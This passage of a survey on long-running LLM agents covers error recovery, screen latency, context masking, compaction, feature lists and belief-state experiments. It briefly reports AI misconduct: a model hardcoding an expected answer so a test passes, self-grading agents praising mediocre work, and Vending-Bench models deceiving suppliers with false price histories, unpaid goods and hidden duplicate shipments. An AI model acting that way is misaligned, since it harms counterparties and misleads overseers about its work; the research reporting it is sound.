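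None of the laboratory studies that favour an index tested its main weakness, which is that it can fall out of date as code changes. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues built each index once and asked questions that required no edits. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) did the same, with a separate index for the exact version of the repository used in each task. These studies show that an index helps an agent understand unchanging code, but Cherny's complaint was about code that changes. Cursor got its best results by using both methods together, which Flaherty also recommends. An agent can use the index to find likely places and then open the files, so the text it edits is current even when the index is not.

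### What noticing an error is worth

Re-observation also lets an agent notice when an action has failed. Suppose that its editing tool replaces one exact passage with another, and that a colleague has reformatted line 42 of auth.ts since the agent last read it. The repair then goes like this:

1. The agent asks the tool to replace the old line 42.
2. The tool returns an error, because that exact text is no longer in the file.
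3. The agent reads the file again and finds the new wording.
4. It repeats the edit with the right text and runs the tests, which pass.

A script that carried out a fixed list of steps without checking would have moved on after step 1 with the bug still in place. The benefit grows with the length of the task. Let n be the number of steps, p the chance that a step fails, and r the share of failures that the agent notices and repairs. If every unrepaired failure ruins the task, the chance of success is

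P = (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent takes 50 steps, each with a 2% chance of failure, and notices none of its failures, the probability of finishing with no unrepaired failures is P = 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the agent repairs 90% of its failures, the chance of an unrepaired failure at each step falls to 0.2%, and P = 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%.

| Share of failures noticed and repaired | Success over 50 steps | Success over 200 steps |
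|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 2% |
| 50% | 61% | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 67% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% |

In this example, the agent fails once every fifty steps on average. If each repair takes three extra steps, repairs add only about 6% to its work.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often aren't. If failures cluster in a few runs, the success rate without repair will be higher than 36%, because more runs will have no failures. But a shared cause also makes failures harder to notice. An agent that has misunderstood the request will check its work against the same misunderstanding, so every step will look correct to it.

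It also assumes that the agent looks at something that would reveal the failure. In a case Cherny describes, a user asks the model to make a test pass, and the model writes the expected answer directly into the code. Running the test again doesn't reveal the failure, because the test now passes.

Finally, it assumes that repairs are quick and that mistakes can be undone. Rereading a file takes about a second and leaves the file unchanged. These assumptions hold for most of a coding agent's work, but not for everything agents do.

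### When the world changes faster than the model answers

Even an agent that senses as often as Brooks advised can take a wrong action based on stale information, because the world can change between when it looks and when it acts. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, studied this in agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. They separate four moments: when the screen changes, when the new picture reaches the agent, when the agent can no longer change its decision, and when the program receives the click.

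Most tests of such agents pause the screen while the model generates its response, which hides the effect of its delay. In one of Chen and Wang's tasks, the agent had to click a notification before it disappeared. The model succeeded in every trial when the screen was paused and failed in every trial when the screen kept running, because it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the notification lasted four seconds.

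The obvious remedy is for the agent to look at the screen again. Chen and Wang tested this by giving the agent three ways to respond when the screen changed while it was thinking. It could keep its original action, run the model again on a newer screenshot, or keep the decision and have a small program correct only the click position or the text to type. The figures are successes out of 100 trials with the model Qwen3.8-27B.

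| What changed on the screen | Keep the action | Run the model again | Correct the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon jumps 96 pixels once, then stays | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

When the balloon drifted at 2 pixels per second, taking a second look before clicking reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%. Chen and Wang attribute this to delay. Running the model again more than doubled the response time, adding up to 6.1 seconds, while the balloon kept drifting. At 4 pixels per second, both methods missed because a click lands a distance vL behind a balloon moving at speed v if the model takes time L to answer. A second look leaves the same gap if the next answer takes just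 as long.

Looking again did work when the screen changed once and then stayed the same. Source files usually behave this way, changing when somebody saves them and then staying the same for minutes or hours. Slowness therefore poses little risk for a coding agent that rereads a file. The risk is greater for agents that work with live prices, chat windows or other people's cursors.

Chen and Wang tested their own controller on five small tasks they had designed, with a correcting program written separately for each. This program cannot help when the decision itself has become wrong. In one task, for example, a trading signal reversed while the model was thinking, and the agent had to decide again.

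### Failures that the agent does not notice

The recovery calculation depends on r, the share of failures an agent notices and repairs. An agent that observes repeatedly can still miss a failure if the model doesn't take in what the observation shows. For *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by running agents on existing test tasks and finding points where an agent had acted against the evidence in its own transcript. They saved the whole transcript up to each point, so they could give it to other models and ask each one for its next action.

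In one case the agent had to send several colleagues their new passwords through a chat program. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but its click command was invalid. The next observation showed that the conversation with Mike was still open. The agent acted as if the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

Zhang and colleagues tested many models on cases of this kind, in which the environment had not changed as the agent expected. The share of replies that clearly ignored the evidence ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for two versions of Llama, an open model from Meta. In a separate set of cases, the environment had explicitly reported the mistake, but twelve of the thirteen models still went wrong in 18.5% to 40.4% of replies. DeepSeek's reasoning model went wrong in 7%, though its evaluation was incomplete because some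 transcripts were too long for it.

If the first set of rates held for ordinary steps, and the models repaired every failure they did not ignore, the 50-step task would succeed about 81% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 57% with Llama. These estimates are rough. The cases came from points where some agent had already gone wrong, so ordinary failures are probably easier to notice. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A language model judged the replies, and it agreed with human labels in only about 76% of a sample.

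### Silent tools and actions that cannot be undone

An agent can't always tell from a command's output whether the command had any effect. The Unix command `sed -i`, for example, replaces text in a file without printing anything, and it also finishes silently and without an error if the text is not there. An empty search result is ambiguous too, because the code may not exist or the agent may have searched for the wrong word.

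An agent can resolve this ambiguity by making a second observation whose result would differ between the two cases, such as searching for the new text after a replacement. But it has to detect that the first output was uninformative, and each such check adds another round trip. A tool's designer can remove the ambiguity without the extra round trip by having the tool return the number of replacements it made.

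An agent can notice other failures but cannot undo them. If it has sent Mark's password to Mike, rereading the conversation will reveal the mistake but won't take back the message. The agent can tell Mark to change his password, but that is a different kind of repair and takes more work. If one failure in five were like this, an agent that noticed 90% of its failures could repair only 72% of them, and its success rate over 50 steps would fall from 90% to about 76%.

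Coding agents avoid much of this because software developers already keep old versions of their files. In the Latent Space interview, Cherny says some users have Claude Code save a version after every change so they can easily go back. He would prefer the agent to run all its code in an isolated container whose state it could save and restore, but says setting one up is too much work for most people. Both methods protect a project's files, but they cannot recall an e-mail, reverse a payment or restore a record the agent has deleted from someone else's database.

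## Keeping a long task coherent, 2025 to 2026

An agent can reread a file such as auth.ts to learn its current contents, but it has to rely on the transcript for the user's request, the fixes it has already tried and rejected, and its reason for opening the file. Every new observation makes the transcript longer, and by the hundredth turn the request may be one sentence among 200,000 tokens of code and test output. Rereading keeps the agent's information current but makes the purpose of the work harder to find. In 2025 and 2026 developers tried several ways to shorten the transcript, each of which removes text that the agent might need later.

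### What rereading costs

If the harness sends the whole transcript every time, the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Suppose that each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The model receives 2,000 tokens at turn 1, 4,000 at turn 2 and 200,000 at turn 100, which adds up to

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens.

If the harness keeps only the last ten turns, at 2,000 tokens each, the input stops growing at 20,000 tokens. The first ten turns take 2,000 × 55 = 110,000 tokens and the other ninety take 90 × 20,000 = 1.8 million, for a total of about 1.9 million. Doubling the task to 200 turns raises that total to only 3.9 million, compared with 40.2 million if the harness keeps every turn.

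Caching lets providers reuse earlier computation, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) puts the price of a reused token at 10% of the ordinary price. If a harness keeps the whole transcript, only the 2,000 new tokens at each turn cost the full price. But from turn 11 on, a harness that drops the oldest turn changes the beginning of the text at every step, so it can reuse almost nothing.

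| What the harness sends | Tokens received over 100 turns | Tokens received at turn 100 | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 10.1 million | 200,000 | about 1.2 million |
| Last ten turns | 1.9 million | 20,000 | about 1.8 million |

These figures leave out the standing instructions, the model's output and any fee for storing text in the cache. On these assumptions, keeping the whole transcript is cheaper until turn 171. But caching doesn't help the model's attention, because at turn 100 the model still has to find the relevant information among 200,000 tokens.

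### Recall in a long context

Researchers test recall by placing one fact in a long text and asking the model for it. Accuracy usually falls as the text gets longer, which Anthropic's guide to context engineering calls "context rot." The guide offers two explanations. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, or 40 billion for a text of 200,000 tokens. Models have also seen far more short texts than long ones in training. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual, and steeper in some models than in others.

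Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, measured attention weights in newer open models as they answered research questions by searching and opening web pages. These weights set how much each earlier piece of text contributes to what the model produces next. By the end of a run, observations made up more than 85% of the text. Yet when a model began its next piece of reasoning, observations received only 25.6% of the attention, while the model's own earlier reasoning received 53.7%. The latest observation got about 10%, the one before it 1.7%, and older ones about 0.7% each. Attention to the model's reasoning rose again for the oldest turns, where it had first broken the question into parts.

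On this evidence, a model in a long run attends mostly to its latest observation and its own recent thoughts, a little to its first plan, and very little to the middle. The evidence is indirect. A model may ignore an old page because it has already written down what it needed, and attention weights do not show whether it could still find a fact if asked. Zhang and colleagues measured three models, none of them proprietary. In a March 2026 post on harness design, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had improved substantially at retrieving information from long contexts, so the size of the decline depends partly on the model.

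### Masking old observations

If models make little use of old observations, a harness can remove them with little loss. Observation masking replaces each older observation with a short placeholder and leaves the agent's reasoning and tool calls in place. With a window of M turns, the harness at turn t masks the observations from every turn before t − M.

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with a more elaborate method, having a model summarise old turns. The study used SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, and tool output made up about 84% of an average turn in the first runs. At that share, masking one of the 2,000-token turns above would leave about 320 tokens. With the last ten outputs kept whole, the model would receive about 3.2 million tokens over 100 turns. Its input would grow slowly, reaching about 49,000 tokens at turn 100.

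The main test covered the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with up to 250 turns for each. The masking runs kept the last ten outputs. In the summary runs, a separate model call condensed 21 turns at a time and left the last ten turns unchanged. Each cell gives the results for runs with the whole transcript, with masking and with summaries, in that order.

| Model | Problems solved (%) | Cost per problem |
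|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 / 15.0 / 16.0 | $1.12 / $0.55 / $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0 / 24.6 / 24.8 | $0.51 / $0.46 / $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 / 54.8 / 53.8 | $1.29 / $0.61 / $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 / 35.6 / 36.0 | $0.41 / $0.18 / $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4 / 36.4 / 31.4 | $0.56 / $0.24 / $0.25 |

Masking and summaries both cut the cost by 40% to 57% in every row except the second, where runs were short. In the first four rows, the two methods solved nearly the same number of problems, differing by a point or less, with margins of error of three to four points. In the last row, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before it acted, masking lowered the solve rate by four points and summaries lowered it by nine. Both losses are significant by the researchers' own statistics, which contradicts Lindenbauer and colleagues' conclusion that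 neither method significantly lowers the solve rate.

The best window size also depends on the harness. The ten-turn window gave much worse results in OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, and masking caught up with summaries there only after the researchers tuned the window. They suspect this is because OpenHands leaves failed attempts in the transcript, whereas SWE-agent removes some of them, so ten turns in OpenHands contain less useful information. A fixed window also hides observations by age, regardless of whether they are still true. It can hide the contents of an unchanged file and keep the old text of one that the agent has just rewritten.

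Masking suits coding because the agent can reread a file. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for their search agents by saving every page outside the transcript, so an agent could reopen a page after the harness had masked it. They left the last five observations unmasked. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents, and its rows below all use Zhang and colleagues' best search engine. The other two tests used the live web.

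| Model | Test | Correct, whole transcript (%) | Correct, with masking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | BrowseComp-Plus | 62.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | BrowseComp-Plus | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | BrowseComp-Plus | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | BrowseComp-Plus | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | xBench-DeepSearch | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GAIA | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Masking helped most when the search engine found the right pages but the model had trouble finding the answer among irrelevant text. With a weak search engine, the gain was usually about six points, since the transcript held little evidence to uncover. Models that already handled irrelevant text well lost about as much as they gained. Masking corrected about three answers for every one it spoiled with Qwen3.5-35B, but only about one for every one it spoiled with GPT-OSS-120B. The spoiled answers also took more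 tool calls, because the agent had to search again for evidence that the harness had hidden. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-OSS-120B made about 69 more tool calls per question and gained 0.1 points.

The pattern has exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash started at 80.5% on BrowseComp-Plus and still gained 3.8 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained eight points on one live test and lost nearly five on another, GAIA, although its starting scores were less than three points apart. The GAIA percentages are all consistent with a set of 103 questions, which would make the loss five questions. Zhang and colleagues call their account descriptive and do not claim that it predicts results elsewhere, so developers would still have to test masking on their own model and task.

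Their harness never masked error messages, a detail relevant to how well an agent recovers from mistakes. When the researchers masked those messages too, the share of failed attempts to open a page rose from 18.6% to 22.6% with their smallest model and from 20.4% to 24.6% with the next larger one.

Companies have built the same idea into their products. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a feature that clears old tool calls and results when the transcript nears its limit. Waiting until then keeps the earlier text unchanged for long stretches, so the provider can keep reusing the computation already done on it. In a 100-turn search test, the feature cut token use by 84%, close to the 81% saving in the ten-turn calculation above. Anthropic also reports a 29% improvement on an internal set of search tasks, but gives neither the scores nor the number of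 tasks.

A harness can also keep bulky results out of the transcript from the start. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code that filtered tool output before any of it reached the context window. Accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

### Compaction and what it discards

Masking does not remove the agent's own words, so the transcript keeps growing until the harness has to compact it by summarising those words too. This is riskier than masking because much of what the summary replaces exists nowhere else.

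Suppose that at turn 12 of the login repair the user adds that an old mobile app must still be able to log in. At turn 80 the context window fills up, and the summary records that the expiry bug is fixed, the tests pass and the next job is to tidy the login code, but it omits the mobile app requirement. Because that requirement is not in auth.ts and no test covers it, the agent can reread every file before every edit, see each test pass, and still break the app's login.

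Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes choices about what to keep as irreversible, because the harness makes them before anyone knows what later turns will need. The lost text is recoverable only if the harness has stored the original, for example in a session log. Repeated summaries add to the loss. In the version that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested, each new summary covered the previous summary and the turns since, so a condition that dropped out once could not come back. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), both of Anthropic, also warn that summaries lose detail and drift. Anthropic advises developers to develop the summarising instruction using records of complicated past runs, first making sure that it captures everything relevant and only then trimming it.

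Summaries also made runs longer, which Lindenbauer and colleagues did not expect. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 52 turns on average with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the whole transcript. The researchers suggest that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to give up, though they did not test this. The summarising calls accounted for up to 7.2% of the cost per problem, partly because each call processes a new stretch of text and can reuse little earlier computation.

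They then combined the methods, masking old outputs from the beginning and summarising only after 43 turns had built up. On 50 problems with Qwen3-Coder, the combination cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone. Its solve rate was also 2.6 percentage points higher than that of the agent with the whole transcript, a difference of little more than one problem. Combining the methods without adjusting the settings raised the cost.

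Some of compaction's failures come from the model that writes the summary. Anthropic ran three of its models on BrowseComp with the same compaction setup. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room it had, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic concludes that its models have become better at choosing what to remember. But the later models are also stronger in general and might have scored higher without compaction, so the comparison doesn't show whether better summaries caused the gains. Sonnet 4.5's flat result is better evidence, because a model that used its summaries well should have gained something from the extra room.

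### Notes, progress files and feature lists

An agent can also keep notes in files on what it will need later, and neither masking nor compaction affects them. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a test without such notes. Engineers asked Opus 4.5 to "build a clone of claude.ai" and ran it over many context windows, with compaction switched on. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and ran out of context with a feature half-built and undocumented. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the application to work again.

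Later in a project, an agent starting a new session instead looked around, saw that many features worked, and declared the job finished. More looking would not have helped, because inspecting the application could not reveal which features the user wanted but did not yet have. Like Etzioni's softbot, the agent needed a complete list before it could tell that it had finished.

Anthropic's remedy was to write one. A first session expands the request into a file of features, more than 200 in this case, and marks each of them as failing. One entry states that the "New chat" button creates a fresh conversation, and gives five steps for checking it. The same session writes a script that starts the application, a log of progress and a first saved version of the code. Prabaker and Wilson describe what every later session then does:

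1. It reads the progress log, starts the application and checks that the basics work.
2. It picks one feature still marked as failing, builds it, and tries it out in a web browser.
3. If the feature works, the session saves the code and marks the feature as passing.
4. If any feature still fails, a new session begins with an empty context window.

The log only grows, like a transcript, while the feature list is a small state record whose entries change from failing to passing. The team stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text, though the format doesn't prevent an agent from doing so.

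A list like this can carry mistakes forward as well as intentions. Wilson noted that the early version could commit later sessions to hundreds of features, some of them based on bad design decisions. Agre and Chapman had raised the same objection to treating a plan as a program. In a later harness, Anthropic therefore had the planning agent describe the product and its general design but leave out technical details, so that an early error would not spread through later work.

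The list is also useful only if items are ticked off accurately. Anthropic found that agents asked to assess their own work tend to praise it, even when a person can see that it is mediocre, so it added a separate agent that clicks through the running application and grades it. In one comparison, a single agent and the full harness each received a one-sentence request for a tool for making retro video games. The single agent's tool looked plausible, but when the engineer started a game, the characters did not respond to the controls. The full harness produced a version that could be played, at more than 20 times the cost. Each arrangement was run only once, and the engineer who had designed the harness judged the results. The grading agent also needed improvement, because in early runs it found real faults and then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway.

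VentureBeat reported at the time that the demonstration in Anthropic's November post covered only web applications, and that Anthropic had not established whether one general agent or several specialised ones work better over many sessions.

Evidence on the value of notes in other tasks also comes mostly from Anthropic. Giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for notes raised its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 60.4% to 67.2%. In a long run of Pokémon, Claude Sonnet 3.5 used its folder to transcribe what characters told it. By step 14,000 it had written 31 files, two of them nearly identical notes on caterpillar Pokémon, but had got no further than the game's second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had three gym badges, which mark a player's progress, and ten files sorted into folders. One file held lessons from its own failures, such as which wall it had confirmed to be solid. Opus 4.6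 is a much stronger player in other ways, so its notes don't explain the whole difference. But Sonnet 3.5's files show that giving a model a place to write doesn't ensure that it takes useful notes.

### Costs of the design and costs of a model

In 2025 Anthropic's engineers noticed that Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work as it approached the point it treated as its context limit, even if the task was unfinished. They called this "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix the problem well enough, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. Context resets helped, in which the harness clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a written handover. Resets added delay and used more tokens, and the new agent had only the information in the handover.

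Anthropic reports that the behaviour largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, and the team went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the leftover resets as "dead weight". Prabaker and Wilson say that Opus 4.5 still showed the behaviour and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic's written posts agree on Opus 4.5, but none of these accounts gives a rate for how often a model stopped early, so the exact model is uncertain. All of them agree that a newer model removed the need for resets.

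The team then removed other parts of the harness one at a time. With Opus 4.6, it stopped dividing the work into successive features, and Prabaker reports a two-hour build that was still coherent. The team kept the planner because the agent built a smaller product without one.

The tendency to wrap up early came from particular models rather than the loop, since it went away while the loop stayed the same. The input, however, grows with any model because the loop adds to a transcript and sends it again, though caching makes this cheaper. As long as the context window is finite, compaction will involve guessing what the agent will need later, although better models guess more accurately.

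Recall declines partly because of the architecture, since every transformer has to relate each token to the others. But two Qwen models with the same architecture and size gained 11.7 and 3.7 points from Zhang and colleagues' masking, so training must account for much of the difference. Premature completion also has mixed causes. A better model may infer that an application lacks something and can request details from the user, but it cannot find a requirement in files that do not contain it. This is why the feature list helped even with a model that, according to the written accounts, no longer rushed at its context limit.

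### A simulated year in business

Building an application takes hours, and running its tests regularly reminds the agent of the goal. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* sets a much longer task with fewer reminders. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, ordering by e-mail, setting prices and paying daily fees. It also has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the money in its account at the end. A run takes many millions of tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so no context window could hold it.

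The results below date from September 2026. Those for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each is an average of five or six runs.

| Model | Multiple of the starting $500 | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.0 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.9 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.4 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.9 | $10,937 |
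| Grok 4.7 | 21.1 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5 | $9,235 |

Even the last of the six multiplied its money many times over, so all of them kept working at the task in a basic sense. Newer models did not always do better. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,950 less than Opus 5, though the difference may be chance, since Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 for Opus 5.

The score does not reflect how an agent made its money. Andon Labs found that the three newest models in the table all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Grok's policy shows that an agent's notes can sustain bad conduct through a long run, just as they can sustain a goal.

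An agent can also misread its situation while remembering its goal. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 finished twelfth in a test of running a vending machine for a year, after treating the whole year as an examination. It recognised the test and recalled from the published paper that every product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a fixed price sensitivity. When a supplier went out of business, it took the failure for a trap. It treated customers' complaints as exam questions and suspected that its trading partners were not real. It also bargained weakly, and its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

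Fable 5.2 was right that it was in a test, and the test's description says that suppliers may cheat or fail. But it used that knowledge badly, because the money counted whether or not the suppliers were real. Looking more often could not have corrected this mistake, because a supplier's closing notice reads the same whether the closure is a trap or bad luck. Small orders and weak bargaining would also hurt an agent that trusted its suppliers, so the ranking alone does not show how much the suspicion hurt Fable 5.2's performance.

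## Agents that keep an explicit record of the present state

A progress file or feature list records what a developer expects an agent to need later. Some researchers have built a fuller record, which the agent revises after every action so that it always describes the current state. The argument for such a record is based on a theory much older than language models.

### Why the latest observation is not enough

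*Agent-BRACE* traces the theory to a 1965 paper by Karl Johan Åström on controlling a process whose state is only partly known, a problem now called a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent cannot see the environment's state directly. Each action may change that state, and each observation reveals only part of it.

Suppose that an agent reads the message "someone toggled the lock on beta.log". If the file was unlocked before, it is now locked, and if it was locked, it is now unlocked. The same observation supports opposite conclusions, so the agent has to combine it with what it already believed. The standard rule for updating a belief state does this:

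bₜ(s′) = η · O(oₜ | s′, aₜ₋₁) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, aₜ₋₁) · bₜ₋₁(s)

where:

- bₜ₋₁(s) is the probability that the agent gave to state s before its last action.
- T(s′ | s, aₜ₋₁) is the chance that the environment goes from s to s′ after that action, including any changes that others make in the meantime.
- Σₛ adds up the ways of arriving at s′ from every state the environment might have been in. The result is a prediction, which the agent can calculate before it looks.
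- O(oₜ | s′, aₜ₋₁) is the chance of getting this particular observation if the state is now s′.
- η is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The file beta.log is either locked or unlocked. Suppose the agent has just checked it and found it unlocked. While the agent works on something else, a background job has a 10% chance of reversing the lock at each step, without notice. After three steps, a monitor that is right 90% of the time reports that the file is locked.

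| Event | Calculation | Probability that the file is locked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checks the file | None needed | 0 |
| One step passes | 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A second step passes | 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.1 | 0.18 |
| A third step passes | 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1 | 0.244 |
| The monitor reports "locked" | 0.9 × 0.244 ÷ (0.9 × 0.244 + 0.1 × 0.756) | 0.744 |

Although the monitor is right 90% of the time, the agent should be only about 74% sure that the file is locked, because it had good reason to expect the file to be unlocked. The earlier rows show that, without a new observation, the probability that the file is locked keeps climbing towards 0.5, at which point the original check is no longer useful.

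An agent can rarely compute this sum for a whole environment. The number of lock combinations doubles with each extra file, just as Ginsberg's count for universal plans doubled with each sensor, and nobody can supply T and O for an office or a website. Language-model agents therefore keep a written approximation, which the model revises.

### An experiment with changing locks

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested whether a model can keep track of the present state and act on it. Their agent manages three log files and report.txt. Each file is in one of two folders and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file into the archive folder without touching a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It issues one command per turn for at most eight turns.

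The opening message lists every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file and reports which file, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can use a turn to check a file's lock.

This task has none of the unreliable monitor's uncertainty, because every change is announced. To maintain its belief state, the agent only has to count toggles. An even number leaves a file's lock as the agent last knew it, and an odd number reverses it. A short program that replays the history gets every lock right. In every version of the experiment, the prompt includes the full history of commands and observations, so the agent always has the information it needs.

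Mouseli and Moayedi varied whether the model reasoned before each command and how much of its earlier replies the harness kept. They used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small open models that can answer with or without reasoning. Both models' standard prompt format deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the choice of what to keep matters in ordinary use. The violation rate is the share of attempted moves and deletions that targeted a locked file, excluding attempts that would have failed anyway because the file was elsewhere.

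| Reasoning before each command | Kept from earlier replies | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns (%) | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns (%) | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Yes | Commands and short notes | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Yes | Everything, including reasoning | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Most of the improvement came from reasoning afresh at each turn. In short runs, this cut Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, and keeping the earlier reasoning cut it by another 0.5, which is within the margin of error. In runs of sixteen turns with seven toggles, keeping the earlier reasoning cut the rate by a further 2.8 points, with a margin of error from 0.6 to 5.1. Keeping the earlier reasoning also shortened Qwen3-8B's new reasoning in the short runs, from about 8,300 characters per turn when the harness deleted it to about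 3,600.

The reasoning agents committed fewer violations even though they did more of the task. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B archived 1.43 files per run and completed the whole task in about 75% of runs, compared with 0.82 files and 44% of runs without it.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B checked a file's lock about three times per run, nearly twice as often as it did with reasoning, so its failures were not due to too little checking. It broke the rule on log files 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the last lock setting in its history was "locked", with no toggle since, so the agent acted against a correct and current fact already in its transcript.

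### Notes that go out of date

Mouseli and Moayedi tested what happens when a note becomes wrong. They picked 75 moments at which the agent had correctly written that a log file was unlocked, then gave it two versions of the next observation. One reported no change, so moving the file was still right. The other announced a toggle, which meant the file was now locked. The counts are the number of times Qwen3-8B moved the file.

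| Condition | Moved the file, no change (of 75) | Moved the file after it was locked (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, notes removed | 10 | 10 |
| No reasoning, notes kept | 36 | 31 |
| Reasoning, notes removed | 36 | 19 |
| Reasoning, notes kept | 52 | 21 |

Without reasoning, the agent with notes hardly reacted to the announcement. It moved the file 36 times when that was right and 31 times when it was unsafe, compared with 10 unsafe moves without the note. Notes helped while they were true. At another 75 moments, when the agent had noted that a file was locked and nothing had changed since, notes cut the non-reasoning agent's unsafe moves from 19 to 3.

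Fresh reasoning made the agent respond to the change, but Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file 21 times. Each time, the file had been toggled before, and the model's reasoning ended in the wrong conclusion that it was unlocked. In eleven cases the model even wrote that the job had toggled the file "again". Mouseli and Moayedi suspected that the model was merging the two announcements, so they numbered each one by the command it followed and told the model that each line was a separate event. In a new comparison, the numbering cut unsafe moves from 26 to 13. It made no clear difference to the agent that did not reason.

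Qwen3.5-9B did better, partly because it sometimes checked the lock again. With reasoning and notes, it moved the newly locked file in only one of 75 cases and checked the lock first in 36.

### What an accurate table does not fix

Reasoning might help only because it gives the model more text in which to compute. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this on 400 saved prompts for each model by changing what came just before the command. One version replaced the model's own reasoning with dots, one per token. Another used reasoning the model had written for a different run. A third gave an accurate table of every file's lock and location, so the agent had no tracking left to do.

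| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 / 43 (49%) | 21 / 52 (40%) |
| Dots | 27 / 58 (47%) | 21 / 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another run | 23 / 28 (82%) | 10 / 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of the present state | 32 / 101 (32%) | 20 / 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 (6%) | 2 / 46 (4%) |

The dots made no difference, so extra length alone was not enough. The table lowered the share of attempts that broke the rule, but the number of violations rose from 21 to 32 for Qwen3-8B and stayed about the same for the other model. Given the table, Qwen3-8B almost stopped checking files (18 times instead of 155) and moved files nearly twice as often (148 times instead of 79). It often moved a file that the table listed as locked. For these models, an accurate account of the state helped much less than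 the model's own reasoning, which connected the state to the rule and the next command.

In another test, Mouseli and Moayedi swapped the reasoning between two versions of a run that differed only in whether one file was locked. When Qwen3-8B received reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as when the file really was unlocked (45). They then changed only the statements about the lock in the model's own reasoning and left its plan alone, which altered whether the file moved in just one pair. The command followed the conclusion of the reasoning even when the stated fact no longer supported it. For example, after one such edit, the reasoning of Qwen3.5-9B described alpha.log as "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file where it was.

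Verma and colleagues reported that the content of ReAct's thoughts mattered little for most of the models they tested. They changed the thoughts in the solved examples, whereas Mouseli and Moayedi changed the reasoning the model was about to act on. A model may ignore the details of an example and still depend heavily on what it has just written.

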